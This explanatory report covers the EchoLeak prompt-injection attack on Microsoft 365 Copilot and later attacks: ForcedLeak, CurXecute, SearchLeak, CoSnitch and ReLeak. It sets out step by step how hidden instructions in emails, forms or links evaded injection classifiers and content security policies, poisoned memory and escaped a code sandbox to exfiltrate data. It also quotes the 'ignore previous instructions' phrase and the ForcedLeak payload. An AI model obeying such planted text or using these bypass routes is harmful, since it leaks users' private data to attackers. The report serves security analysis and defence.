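# Itay Ravia's warnings about the security of AI agents after EchoLeak

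## What EchoLeak was and who said what about it

Itay Ravia is an Israeli security researcher who heads Cato AI Labs, a team at the network security company Cato Networks that looks for security flaws in AI products. In June 2025, when the team was still called Aim Labs and belonged to the start-up Aim Security, it published an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software. The attack, which the team named EchoLeak, let an outsider obtain private data from an employee's messages and files by sending that employee a single email. Ravia and his colleagues also argued that AI agents in general have the same design weakness and need new kinds of protection.

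Ravia came to AI from military intelligence. According to his biography on Cato Networks' website, *Itay Ravia*, he graduated from Talpiot, the Israeli military's selective scientific and technical training programme, and was Director of Research in Unit 8200, its signals intelligence unit. He also holds the Israel Defense Award. Aim Security, founded in 2022, sold software that monitors and filters how businesses use AI. Cato Networks (2025) announced on 3 September 2025 that it had bought the company. SiliconANGLE's *Cato Networks acquires Aim Security to expand AI security capabilities* (2025) cites reports that the price was $350 million. Both of Ravia's employers have therefore sold products meant to address the problem he describes.

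### Agents, retrieval and hidden instructions

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that can fetch data or take actions for a user. EchoLeak exploited the fetching. Suppose an employee asks Copilot how much parental leave the company allows. The underlying language model, then OpenAI's GPT-4, has no information about the company's rules, so Copilot first searches the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal web pages and chat history for relevant passages, then gives them to the model with the question. Engineers call this method retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. All the text the model reads to produce an answer, whatever its source, is the context.

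Now suppose one of the passages comes from a stranger's email. It looks like a guide to leave policy, but it also contains an instruction to add the employee's salary to the end of any answer. The model receives the question, the staff handbook and the stranger's instruction as one stretch of text, and it may follow that instruction as if the employee had typed it. Hiding instructions in content that a model reads, so that the model follows them, is called indirect prompt injection. It does little harm in this example because the answer appears only on the employee's own screen. To steal the data, an attacker also needs a way to move it out of the company, which is called exfiltration.

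### How the attack worked

*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) gives the fullest account. The attack begins with an email from outside the company. Microsoft used classifiers trained to recognise prompt injection, which it calls XPIA (cross-prompt injection attack), to keep such messages away from the model. Aim's email got past them because its instructions seemed to address the human recipient and never mentioned an AI system.

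Copilot then had to retrieve the email. Retrieval systems commonly represent each passage as a point in a mathematical space, with passages of similar meaning close together, and select the ones nearest to the question. An email on one subject would come up only for questions about that subject. The team therefore wrote a long email covering many routine workplace subjects, so that different parts would match different questions. They did not know which retrieval method Copilot used. Ravia reports that in their demonstration the email came up for questions on various topics, but he gives no success rate.

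Once the email was in the context, it instructed the model to find the most sensitive information there and write it into the web address of an image. Aim Labs coined the term "LLM scope violation" for this step, in which untrusted content makes a large language model use trusted data without the user's consent. The attacker could reach only what was in the context at that moment, but that included the whole conversation and anything Copilot had fetched from the employee's mail and files.

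Browsers load images automatically, so the browser would send the image's address, and the private data in it, to the attacker's server. Microsoft had two defences against this. Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers, but it failed to recognise some ways of writing them. A content security policy, which lists the sites from which a web page may load material, then stopped the browser from contacting unknown servers. The researchers got round this policy through a Microsoft Teams service that was on the list and would fetch outside content for the browser. The email also contained an instruction never to refer to it, so the employee would not see it among the sources that Copilot normally cites.

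Ravia counts four protections that failed: the injection classifiers, the removal of external links, the content security policy and the source references. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study from George Washington University, describes the same attack chain. Removing links and restricting where a page may load images from are ordinary web security, and Ravia calls the chain a mixture of traditional vulnerabilities and AI vulnerabilities, with prompt injection at its core. Microsoft could repair the web faults without changing how a language model handles text.

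### What "zero-click" meant

A zero-click attack works without the victim opening, clicking or approving anything. The term is familiar from attacks on mobile phones. Aim's team developed their attack in steps. Their first working version showed the employee a link and worked only if the employee clicked it. A later version used an image, but the employee had to accept an invitation to a site on SharePoint, Microsoft's system for internal web pages. With the route through Teams, the employee no longer had to accept an invitation.

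According to Ravia, the email has no effect until the employee asks Copilot a question to which it seems relevant. Adir Gruss, Aim Security's co-founder and chief technology officer, described the trigger differently to the Fortune reporter Sharon Goldman. Goldman (2025) writes in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* that, by his explanation, Copilot scans the user's emails in the background, and so reads the message and follows it without the user asking a question.

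Ravia's version is more credible. A good part of his post is about raising the odds that Copilot would retrieve the email, which would have been pointless if Copilot passed every incoming message to the model. Gruss may have meant the indexing of mail for later searches, which would reconcile the accounts. Either way, the label is accurate in the sense that mattered to a victim, because an employee could be attacked while using Copilot normally, even if they ignored the email or never opened it. But if Ravia is right, an employee who never used Copilot was not exposed.

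Aim presented EchoLeak as the first zero-click attack on an AI agent, and the summary of Ravia's post calls it "the first known zero-click AI vulnerability". Later in the post he limits the claim to widely used generative AI products and to attacks that neither rely on specific user behaviour nor restrict the data taken. He writes that earlier attacks either required the user to point a chatbot at a malicious resource or could extract only very restricted data. Simon Willison, the programmer who gave prompt injection its name, saw less novelty in it. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, a blog entry that borrows the title of the post it discusses, called the attack "an extended variant" of ones already seen in a dozen products. Ravia's more limited claim is compatible with that description, because stealing data through a link was already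 an old technique and Aim added a version that worked in a major office product without the click.

### Disclosure and Microsoft's response

Gruss told Goldman that the team took about three months to reverse engineer Copilot. They found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it to the Microsoft Security Response Center. Microsoft attempted a fix in April but discovered further security problems around the flaw in May. It issued the final patch that month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Aim waited until the repair was complete before publishing on 11 June.

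On the same day, Microsoft published the flaw's entry in the international catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711. It had reserved the number on 9 April, according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the entry with later additions. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, or "critical". The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which makes its own assessments, rated it 7.5, or "high". Both agreed that an attacker could act over the network, without an account or any action by the victim, and that the loss of confidentiality was high. Microsoft also judged that the damage could spread beyond the vulnerable component and that an attacker might alter some data, but NIST accepted neither point.

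Aim Labs' web page about the flaw, *EchoLeak*, advertises a "complete compromise of Copilot data integrity", and Ravia's post has nearly the same phrase. The scores don't support that wording. In security, integrity means that nobody has tampered with the data, whereas EchoLeak threatened confidentiality. Microsoft rated the impact on integrity as low, and NIST rated it as none.

A Microsoft spokesperson thanked Aim for reporting the problem before it affected any customers. The spokesperson told Goldman that the company had already updated its products, so customers did not need to do anything, and that it was adding further layers of defence. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency also recorded no exploitation when it assessed the flaw on 14 June. No evidence contradicts Microsoft's statement that no customers were affected, but most of the other assurances are not independent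 of Microsoft. Ravia cites Microsoft's confirmation, adding only that Aim knew of no affected customers, and Reddy and Gujral cite Aim Labs.

Gruss was less satisfied with the pace, and told Goldman that five months was "on the (very) high side of something like this". He said the delay was partly because the flaw was new, so it took time to find the right teams inside Microsoft and explain the problem to them. He also said that Microsoft's staff had called the finding groundbreaking.

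### Ravia's statements and Gruss's

The best-known lines about EchoLeak come from Goldman's Fortune article, which quotes Gruss but no other researcher and does not mention Ravia. Gruss said he "would be terrified" of deploying AI agents, and he traced the problem to agents handling trusted and untrusted data in the same "thought process". He also speaks for the company in teiss' *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Hackers Steal Data*.

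Ravia's own public record is short. In February 2025, a few weeks after Aim had reported the flaw to Microsoft and four months before it became public, he wrote a general introduction to attacks on language models, *All you need to know about prompt attacks* (Ravia, 2025). He warned that agents were an opportunity to build "very capable, poorly-secured applications" and would make new chains of vulnerabilities possible, and he promised more in the next post. On 11 June, Aim Security issued a press release in which Ravia, as head of Aim Labs, said that "AI is fundamentally re-writing the security playbook" and that even robust business tools could be used for automated data theft. He did not discuss the design of agents there, and the technical post on EchoLeak is much more specific. A year later, in *DuneSlide*, Ravia (2026) wrote about two critical flaws in the coding tool Cursor. Cato's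 biography of him mentions talks on AI agents and other technical subjects without naming any, and interviews with him, if there are any, are hard to find.

The two men agree on much of the diagnosis, but Gruss alone makes some of the strongest claims. In the comparison below, a runtime guardrail is a control that inspects, and can block, what a model reads, writes or does while it runs.

| Claim | Ravia, in signed posts | Gruss, in Fortune |
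|---|---|---|
| The cause is a design flaw common to AI agents | Yes, "general design flaws" in RAG applications and agents | Yes, the mixing of trusted and untrusted data |
| Other products may be vulnerable | Yes, any that rely on a language model and accept untrusted input | Yes, naming Salesforce's Agentforce and MCP, Anthropic's standard for connecting AI assistants to other applications |
| Agents need runtime guardrails | Yes | Yes, as one of two remedies |
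| The long-term fix is a new design | Not stated | Yes |
| Microsoft was slow | Not stated | Yes |
| Companies should be afraid to deploy agents | Not stated | Yes |

Even the technical post is best read as the team's work, published on Cato's website under the name of Ravia, who led the team. He writes as "we" throughout, Aim Labs' page about the flaw lists no author, and Infosecurity Magazine credited the June report to the Aim Labs researchers as a group. There is also more than one version of the text. The magazine quoted a sentence about Copilot's permission model that is absent from the version on Cato's site, and the concluding claims differ in wording. Cato dates its version 31 May 2025, eleven days before the disclosure, but its dates are not dependable. It dates *When Public Prompts Turn Into Local Shells* (Abu, 2025) to 8 January 2025, though that post concerns a flaw whose CVE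 number is far higher than the one Microsoft reserved for EchoLeak that April.

The team's statements conflict on whether customers could have prevented the attack. Ravia writes that, as far as the researchers knew, no administrator's setting could have done so. Aim Labs, on the company's page, attributed the risk to Copilot's default configuration and said that organisations can set Copilot to disregard external email. If that setting worked as described, customers did have a defence before Microsoft's patch, but using it would have prevented Copilot from drawing on messages from clients or suppliers.

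## The claim that the design of agents is at fault

Microsoft's patch closed the route that Aim Labs had found. Ravia's larger claim is that the attack exploited "general design flaws" that other RAG applications and agents share, in which case the patch left the cause in place. Neither he nor Gruss sets out the reasoning in steps, but their statements amount to this argument:

1. An agent gives its language model trusted text, such as the user's question and the company's files, in the same context as untrusted text, such as a stranger's email.
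2. The model has no reliable way to tell instructions it should follow from data it should only read.
3. The agent can read whatever its user can read.
4. Therefore, anyone who can get text into the context can turn the user's access to their own purposes.

Copilot clearly mixed the two kinds of text, since retrieval put outside emails next to internal files. Kirsten Doyle wrote in Information Security Buzz that Copilot inherits the user's access rights and was designed on the assumption that only trusted people give it commands.

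The premise about instructions and data needs more support. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 blog post by David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the fullest defence of it. A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far. The user's question and the stranger's email both enter that calculation as tokens, with no inherent difference between a command and a piece of data. Developers can make attacks harder by training a model to give some text priority or by labelling outside content as data, but these methods add a distinction that the underlying technology doesn't contain.

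Models don't obey every hidden instruction, and the same attack can work once and fail the next time. But Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, points out that an attacker can phrase an instruction in endless ways, so a developer can't be confident that a protection will work every time. Ravia adds that GPT-4's skill at office work was a "double-edged sword", because a model that can follow complicated, loosely worded requests from an employee can also follow them from an attacker.

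The conclusion is a little too strong. The attacker gains influence over how the model uses the employee's access, but not the access itself. They can't browse the files, the model may not follow their instructions, and they still need a way to get any data out.

### The comparison with older software

To explain the danger of a single "thought process", Gruss asked Goldman to imagine a person who does everything he reads. Gruss said such a person "would be very easy to manipulate", and that the same basic kind of problem had already caused "20, 30 years of suffering and vulnerability". Goldman's article dates the earlier flaws to the 1990s but doesn't name any.

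Gruss may have had buffer overflows in mind, since Ravia also uses them as a comparison. In a buffer overflow, a program sets aside a fixed amount of memory for some input and fails to check that the input fits. The excess spills into neighbouring memory, where an attacker can use it to change what the program does. SQL injection, an attack on databases, has a similar cause. A website pastes a visitor's text into a database command, and the database executes part of that text. Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection and made the same comparison in his comments on EchoLeak.

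David C accepts the resemblance but considers it dangerous to compare prompt injection with SQL injection, because the comparison suggests that the same fix will work. Developers can send commands and values to a database separately, and the database will never execute a value, whatever it contains. Some processors similarly tag memory according to its purpose. A language model doesn't separate instructions from data in this way, so prompt injection may never have a complete fix of this kind. Even SQL injection, which researchers first described in the 1990s, became rare only after a decade of breaches. If David C is right, Gruss's comparison is too hopeful, because the engineers who repaired older software could rely on a separation that language models lack.

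### What "LLM scope violation" adds

Ravia says that in an LLM scope violation, the attacker's instructions make the model "attend to trusted data" without the user's "explicit consent". He considers this a breach of least privilege, the principle that each part of a system gets only the access its task needs. An email from outside the organisation should not be able to direct the model to the organisation's internal data.

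The definition of a scope violation covers only one kind of prompt injection. An email that makes Copilot misreport the email's own contents is an injection but not a scope violation. The wording is loose, because a language model attends, in the technical sense, to everything in its context. Ravia must mean that the attacker's instructions determine how the model uses the data. "Explicit consent" is also a demanding standard, since an employee who asks Copilot a question rarely approves each document it draws on.

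Ravia explains the idea with an analogy from Unix operating systems. An ordinary Unix program runs with the rights of the person who started it, but a "suid" program can run with the rights of its owner, often the administrator. The command for changing a password works this way because it has to edit a file that ordinary users can't. A carelessly written suid program can give an unprivileged program access to protected files. In the analogy, the email is the unprivileged program and the language model is the suid program.

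Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a component with high privileges makes a request on behalf of someone who lacks them. David C uses the phrase, though Ravia doesn't, and argues that engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy but that language models are "inherently confusable". The password program in Ravia's example does one narrow job, so its author can specify which inputs it accepts, while a language model is useful because it accepts nearly any request in nearly any wording.

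His other analogy, to stack overflows, supports giving scope violations their own name. A stack overflow is a buffer overflow that affects the stack, where a program keeps data including the address it returns to after a subroutine. Engineers protect that address with a stack canary, a known value placed in front of it. Overflowing input normally changes the canary before it reaches the address, and the program stops when it detects the change. Ravia thinks the narrower term was extremely important in developing this defence, and that naming scope violations could likewise help developers build runtime guardrails.

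The comparison makes the proposed guardrails look more reliable than they would be. Checking whether a canary has changed is simple, but recognising a scope violation requires judging what a text implies and what the user wanted. Ravia concedes that detecting an email like Aim's is "inherently difficult (though not completely unattainable)". As a more specific sign, he suggests the email's reference to information elsewhere in the context, which he calls the "core red flag". A filter could look for such references in outside messages, but many honest emails contain them too, such as a customer's request for last month's figures.

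### An email and a salary file

Suppose a finance manager asks Copilot for the company's average pay rise this year and the steps in the annual budget review. Copilot retrieves an internal salary file, which the manager is allowed to open, and an outside email that looks like a guide to budget reviews. The email contains an instruction to write the name and salary of the highest-paid employee into the address of an image.

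| What happens | What caused it | What the file's permissions do |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot retrieves the salary file | The manager's question | Allow it, because the manager may open the file |
| The model calculates the average rise | The manager's question | Nothing, because the text is already in the context |
| The model writes one employee's name and salary into an image address | The outside email | Nothing, for the same reason |
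| The browser requests the image and so sends out the data | The address in the answer | Nothing, because the browser never opens the file |

The manager authorised Copilot to read the file and calculate the average. Answering the question didn't require disclosing any particular employee's salary, and the manager didn't agree to send one to a stranger. But a permission check determines only whether an account may open a file, and it correctly succeeds here because Copilot acts for the manager. Once Copilot has read the file, the salaries are text in the model's context, and file permissions don't control whose instruction leads the model to repeat them. Abhishek Anant Garg, an analyst at the research firm QKS Group, described this gap in CSO Online's *First-ever zero-click attack targets Microsoft 365 Copilot*, saying that agentic AI cannot distinguish "between what it can access and what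 it should".

A check that caught the difference would have to depend on where each instruction came from. David C cites a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, Copilot could not use the salary file while handling the outside email. The attack would fail, but Copilot could no longer freely combine the two sources in one answer, and combining sources is much of the reason for having such an assistant.

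Knowing the source of an instruction isn't always enough to identify a violation either. If the manager asked Copilot to answer a recruiter who wanted to know the salary range for a job, the recruiter's email would properly affect which internal data the model used. So the same two documents can lead to a violation or an ordinary reply, depending on what the user requested.

### Would repairing the web flaws have been enough?

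EchoLeak depended on both a model that followed instructions hidden in an email and web flaws that let the data out. In their case study, *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral match each step to standard lists of software weaknesses. They class the hidden instructions as prompt injection and the route through Teams as server-side request forgery, a web flaw in which an attacker gets a trusted server to fetch an address the attacker chooses. They also say Copilot breached least privilege when it retrieved an outside email during an internal query, before the model read the email. On this analysis, some of the fault belongs to the people who built the application around the model, which supports Ravia's claim that the design of agents is at fault as well as the model.

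The case study also compares how eight defences would affect each part of the attack. A strict content security policy would stop the automatic leak but not the scope violation. Separating outside text from internal text would stop the scope violation but, according to the study's chart, not the leak. Human review of external content is the only defence listed as stopping both.

Those results are weaker evidence than they look. Reddy and Gujral mention "our tests" when explaining the chart, but they acknowledge elsewhere that they ran no experiments and worked only from public information. The chart is also hard to reconcile with their text. It marks restricting Copilot to internal sources by default as failing to stop the leak, yet they write that EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses unknown senders' emails to answer questions about internal projects. The text is more convincing,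 because nothing would lead a model to write the attacker's link if it never received the attacker's instructions.

Willison's "lethal trifecta" explains why blocking the route by which data leaves an agent can prevent theft. An agent is open to data theft when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally, and removing any one of these stops the theft. Willison reports that vendors promptly fixed almost all the earlier attacks he had collected, usually by blocking the route out. So repairing only the web flaws would have stopped EchoLeak as Aim built it.

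Microsoft's experience suggests that such repairs don't last. In 2023 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that text on a web page could make Bing Chat, a forerunner of Copilot, leak data through an image address. Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat*, a post on his blog, says Microsoft fixed the problem that June, at least partly with a content security policy. The following year he found a way to steal emails through links in Microsoft 365 Copilot, and Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot* says that Copilot then appeared to stop displaying links. Aim got past both kinds of protection in 2025. Rehberger then found another way to get data out, which Microsoft closed in March 2026, according to Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*.

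Rehberger still thinks vendors are right to concentrate on the exit, because it is the only part of the trifecta in Copilot that they can realistically control, and he believes no fix for prompt injection works every time. But in the research he published in 2026, he also used a document to plant false entries in Copilot's long-term memory, which affected the user's later conversations even if no data left the company. Closing every exit would therefore have prevented this kind of theft, but an attacker could still have corrupted Copilot's answers.

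### Whether the attack was new

Willison did not consider the scope violation a new pattern and saw no particular need for a term. He thought it was the "original sin" of prompt injection, that models cannot consider the source of tokens when they process them. He lists fourteen earlier cases, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator in February 2025. Ravia partly agrees, since he writes in his post that indirect prompt injection is the best existing category for the attack.

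The best way to judge what Aim added is to compare EchoLeak with Rehberger's earlier attacks. His Bing Chat attack needed no click, but the user had to be chatting with the malicious page open, and the attack took data from that page and the conversation. His 2024 attack on Copilot reached much more data. Instructions in an email made Copilot search for other messages and bring them into the context "without the user's consent". This is close to Ravia's definition, and it came ten months before his term became public. However, the victim had to use Copilot on the malicious item and then click a link, and Aim's attack required neither.

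Ravia's carefully limited claim to a first holds up in this comparison. His broader statement that EchoLeak was "the first practical attack on an LLM application" that adversaries could weaponise does not, because Rehberger had already shown how an attacker could steal sales figures and login codes from the same product. Rehberger's attack required a click, but ordinary phishing shows that such attacks can be practical. Reddy and Gujral make a similar claim to Ravia's, calling EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing concrete data theft in a production system. They took their account of the attack from Aim's publications, so their agreement adds little independent support.

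The narrower term may still be useful. "Prompt injection" refers to how the attacker's text gets its effect, while "scope violation" describes the effect itself, which a guardrail might detect even when it misses the injection. Aim's email got past Microsoft's classifiers, but it still directed its reader to information outside the email. The new term will be justified if it leads to a defence that works, as Ravia says "stack overflow" did. Aim also had a commercial reason to promote the term, since the same post advertises the company's guardrail against scope violations.

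### Reactions in June 2025

Most of the security professionals whom reporters quoted were inclined to accept the broader warning. Ensar Seker, chief information security officer at the threat intelligence company SOCRadar, saw "a broader architectural flaw across the AI assistant space". In SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025), he called for runtime guardrails and a firm separation between trusted and untrusted content. He cited and endorsed Aim's warning but offered no separate evidence. Tim Erlin, a security strategist at Wallarm, told the same outlet that such a finding "was bound to happen" and that Microsoft and the researchers appeared to have handled it well, but he didn't address the design of agents.

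Garg told CSO Online that agents suffer from "context collapse", meaning that they blend data from different security domains. Nader Henein, an analyst at Gartner, expected more flaws of this kind but, unlike Aim, attributed them to the complexity of AI assistants. Developers can in principle make a complex system safer by finding and removing its mistakes, but that won't be enough if the shared context is the cause.

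The sceptics were mostly on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, in a thread that frontpage reproduces. Rehberger, posting as wunderwuzzi23, accepted the "zero-click" label but said researchers had found such exploits in practically every major AI application over the previous two years. Another commenter found it "a bit pretentious" to borrow the vocabulary of more sophisticated attacks for variations on "ignore previous instructions". Willison replied that those instructions were "the entire problem", because developers know how to fix ordinary security bugs but not this one.

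One commenter thought Aim's post made the failings sound more complicated than they were, and blamed poor security at Microsoft. Poor security would explain the incomplete link filter and the overly broad list of approved sites, but not why the model followed a stranger's instructions.

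## Whether other products have the same flaw

Aim Labs had shown EchoLeak working in one product when it published the attack, but Ravia extended the warning to others. In the list of questions that ends his post, he answers "Yes" to whether other AI agents or RAG applications could be vulnerable. He adds that anyone whose application relies at its core on a language model and accepts untrusted input "might be vulnerable to similar attacks". His summary is equally cautious, but in his conclusion he says without qualification that other RAG applications and agents share EchoLeak's design flaws.

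The cautious version is almost impossible to refute, and it covers products that have nothing to leak. For example, a shop's chatbot might read customer reviews, which are untrusted input, but have no access to customer records or other secrets. Researchers can test the version in the conclusion, because if the flaw is general, they should find it in agents that other companies built.

Gruss was more specific, telling Goldman that his biggest concern was that EchoLeak could apply to MCP and Agentforce. MCP is a standard for connecting tools, not an agent, so he presumably meant the agents that use it. Neither he nor Ravia published a working attack on these products in June 2025. Gruss mentioned earlier research in which Aim ran malicious code on developers' machines through coding agents, but he didn't name the agents. Aim hoped its disclosure would make other vendors with similar flaws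 "wake up".

### Agentforce and Cursor

Gruss's concern about Agentforce proved justified within seven weeks. On 28 July 2025 the security company Noma Security reported a flaw in it to Salesforce, according to the security news site The Hacker News (2025). The flaw, which Noma called ForcedLeak, affected businesses that used Agentforce with Web-to-Lead, a feature that collects the details of potential customers, or leads, through a form on a public website.

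An attacker could fill in the form with instructions for the agent, which stayed in the company's sales records until an employee asked the agent about that lead. The instructions, which Willison reproduces in *ForcedLeak*, were to count the company's leads, say what colour red and yellow make, list the leads' email addresses and then display an image whose web address contained that list. The colour question presumably tested whether the agent would accept work unrelated to sales.

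Salesforce had a content security policy, the kind of protection that Aim had bypassed in Copilot, but one of the trusted domains had expired, so an attacker could have taken it over. Salesforce secured the domain again and began enforcing a list of trusted addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*. Both measures keep stolen data from being sent out, but they don't change how the agent treats text that a stranger typed into a form.

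ForcedLeak meets every part of Ravia's definition of a scope violation. The instructions came from an outsider, the data belonged to the company, and the employee had asked about one lead and had not agreed to send the other leads' addresses to anyone. It is also the best single piece of evidence for the prediction, because a different company found it in a different vendor's product, which Gruss had named beforehand.

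The evidence about MCP came from Aim itself. Cursor is a code editor with an AI agent that can write files and run commands on a developer's computer. It connects to outside tools through MCP and lists those connections in a configuration file. Abu, a researcher at Aim Labs, described an attack on Cursor called CurXecute in a post dated 1 August 2025 in Aim's original copy. If a developer has connected a tool that fetches text from outside the company, an attacker can plant instructions in that text telling the agent to add an entry to the configuration file. When the agent does so, Cursor starts the new "tool", which is really a command the attacker chose, with the developer's rights.

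CurXecute resembles a scope violation but doesn't meet the definition, because the damage came from the agent's actions and didn't require the model to use private data. The cause is much the same, though. Aim's team told The Hacker News (2025) that poisoned data could "redirect the agent's control flow" and exploit the developer's privileges. The attack needed no image or link to carry data out, so vendors' usual fixes for leaking assistants would not have prevented it.

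Cursor instead located the fault in the agent's ability to create a sensitive configuration file without the user's approval. Its advisory, which SecurityWeek quotes, said this became dangerous if an attacker combined it with "a separate prompt injection vulnerability". Both descriptions are accurate, but a company that sees the missing approval step as the whole problem can consider the matter finished once it adds one. That step closes the route that Abu found. On Aim's account, however, the agent will still take instructions from strangers and may find another file to change.

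CurXecute therefore only partly supports Gruss's view. The poisoned text came in through MCP, and MCP's configuration file provided the means to run a command, but the missing check was a fault in Cursor, not in the standard.

### Attacks that arrive in a link

In 2026, researchers at Varonis, a data security company, published several attacks on Microsoft's assistants that at first look like EchoLeak. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes one on Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise. The attacker sends an employee a link to Microsoft's real website, with instructions in the part of the address that normally holds search terms. When the employee clicks it, Copilot treats the instructions as a request, searches the employee's mail and puts a message's subject line into the address of an image. Subject lines can be valuable because some services put login codes in them.

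A Microsoft protection turned any web code in Copilot's answer into harmless text, but only once the answer was complete. The browser displayed the answer as Copilot wrote it, so it had already requested the image by then. The request went to Bing, which Copilot's security policy allowed, and Bing's server fetched the attacker's address to analyse the image.

Read literally, Ravia's definition covers SearchLeak, since an outsider's instructions made the model use private data without consent. But the application presented the attacker's text to the model as the employee's own request, so even a model that could perfectly separate its user's instructions from everything else would have followed it. The attack therefore didn't depend on the confusion that Ravia and Gruss blamed, in which a model mistakes a passage in a retrieved document for a command. The closest precedent is cross-site request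 forgery, an old web flaw in which a link makes a site act as if its logged-in user had asked it to. Microsoft could prevent this kind of attack by making the user confirm any request that came from a link. Although SearchLeak is good evidence that leaving assistants with broad access open to outsiders is dangerous, it is only weak evidence of a design flaw in how agents read documents.

The severity scores for SearchLeak differ. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-42824* labels the flaw critical but scores it 6.5 out of 10, which is "medium" on the standard scale. The US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5, or "high", as The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) points out. The difference is probably due to the click that the attack requires. Under the standard formula, a flaw that exposes confidential data over the network and scores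 7.5 with no action by the victim scores 6.5 if the victim has to do something. For EchoLeak, Microsoft gave the higher score.

Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes an attack on the consumer version of Copilot. Here too the attacker put a prompt in a link, and an undocumented setting in the address made Copilot run it as soon as the page loaded. Copilot could then search any accounts the user had connected, such as Gmail or Google Drive, and send out the results by fetching a web address that contained them. The researchers learned about the setting by repeatedly asking Copilot why a prompt could not run automatically. In its explanation, Copilot named the setting and the protections that supposedly disabled it.

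One part of CoSnitch is closer to Ravia's concern. When a user asks Copilot to summarise a web page in which an attacker has hidden instructions, Copilot returns a normal summary but also saves the instructions to its long-term memory, where they influence the user's later conversations until the user deletes them. In one demonstration, the researchers used this to make Copilot describe a known vulnerability as harmless. This is indirect prompt injection, and Varonis gives the same diagnosis as Ravia, that Copilot did not distinguish content to summarise from instructions to follow. It isn't a scope violation, because the attacker corrupts the user's data without needing to use it.

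Varonis reported CoSnitch to Microsoft in December 2025, and Microsoft released the patches about eight months later, on 18 August 2026. Gruss had considered five months very long. Varonis also found a one-click leak, RovoBlast, in the assistant made by the software company Atlassian, so the problem with links isn't confined to Microsoft either.

### ReLeak

On 3 December 2026 Ravia's team returned to Microsoft 365 Copilot, the product in which it had found EchoLeak. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presented three new zero-click attack chains in Copilot. Each began as EchoLeak had, with an outside email that Copilot retrieved when the employee asked an ordinary work question.

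Microsoft's injection classifiers failed again, for much the same reason as in 2025. According to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*, Copilot did not follow blunt commands but could be fooled by instructions that looked like legitimate requests.

The chains differed in how the data left:

- **Through Bing.** Copilot put private data into an image address, the browser loaded the image, and Microsoft's servers passed the data to an outside site. Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, notes that SearchLeak had used a similar channel but needed a click.
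- **Through files.** Copilot created a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file containing a link with private data in its address. Microsoft's background systems processed the file and followed the link. In Cato's tests this happened between one and eight minutes after the conversation had ended, even if nobody opened the file.
- **Through code.** Copilot can write and run short programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that Microsoft's documentation says has no network traffic in or out. The researchers broke the isolation, and a program sent the data directly to an outside server.

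All three are scope violations in Ravia's sense. They are strong evidence for his claim that EchoLeak's cause lay deeper than the faults Microsoft had patched, but they don't support the claim about other vendors, since the product is the same. The route through Bing is a particularly clear case. Bing was already on the list of approved sites that Ravia published in 2025. Varonis used it for SearchLeak, and Cato still found a way through it after Microsoft had dealt with that attack.

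The other two routes came with Copilot's ability to create files and run code. Faisal (2026) concludes in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* that each new ability creates another way for data to leak. Antipov adds that agents customers build with Microsoft's Agent Builder and Copilot Studio can use the same code interpreter, although nobody has confirmed that the flaw extends to them.

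Faisal also quotes the researchers as saying that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak, but doesn't attribute the line to any one of them. The post carries Vitaly Simonovich's name, and Faisal, Antipov and Punto Informatico don't mention Ravia, so the line is best treated as the view of the team Ravia heads, not as his own statement.

The verdict on the injection filters is fair, because the same kind of disguise worked more than a year later. Microsoft did become faster at repairs, however. Cato reported the three chains between 29 July and 20 August, and Microsoft closed the code route on 17 September, the file route on 11 November and the Bing route on 15 November. Each repair took less than four months. Microsoft made the repairs on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

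### How far the cases support the prediction

The table below compares the five disclosures. The Hacker News reported the scores for CurXecute and ForcedLeak, and the score for ReLeak comes from Antipov.

| Attack and product | Finder, publication | What the victim does | Severity out of 10 | Fix | Scope violation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CurXecute, Cursor | Aim Labs, August 2025 | Uses the agent with a tool that fetches outside text | 8.6 | Version 1.3, 29 July 2025 | No, it runs code |
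| ForcedLeak, Salesforce Agentforce | Noma Security, September 2025 | Asks the agent about the attacker's lead | 9.4 | Trusted addresses enforced, expired domain secured | Yes |
| SearchLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise | Varonis, June 2026 | Clicks a link | 6.5 from Microsoft, 7.5 from the US database | Patched by publication | By the wording only |
| CoSnitch, consumer Copilot | Varonis, August 2026 | Clicks a link or, for the memory attack, requests a summary | None given | 18 August 2026 | By the wording only; the memory attack is not |
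| ReLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | Cato AI Labs, December 2026 | Asks an ordinary work question | 8.6 for the code route, raised from 7.4; no public score confirmed for the others | 17 September to 15 November 2026 | Yes |

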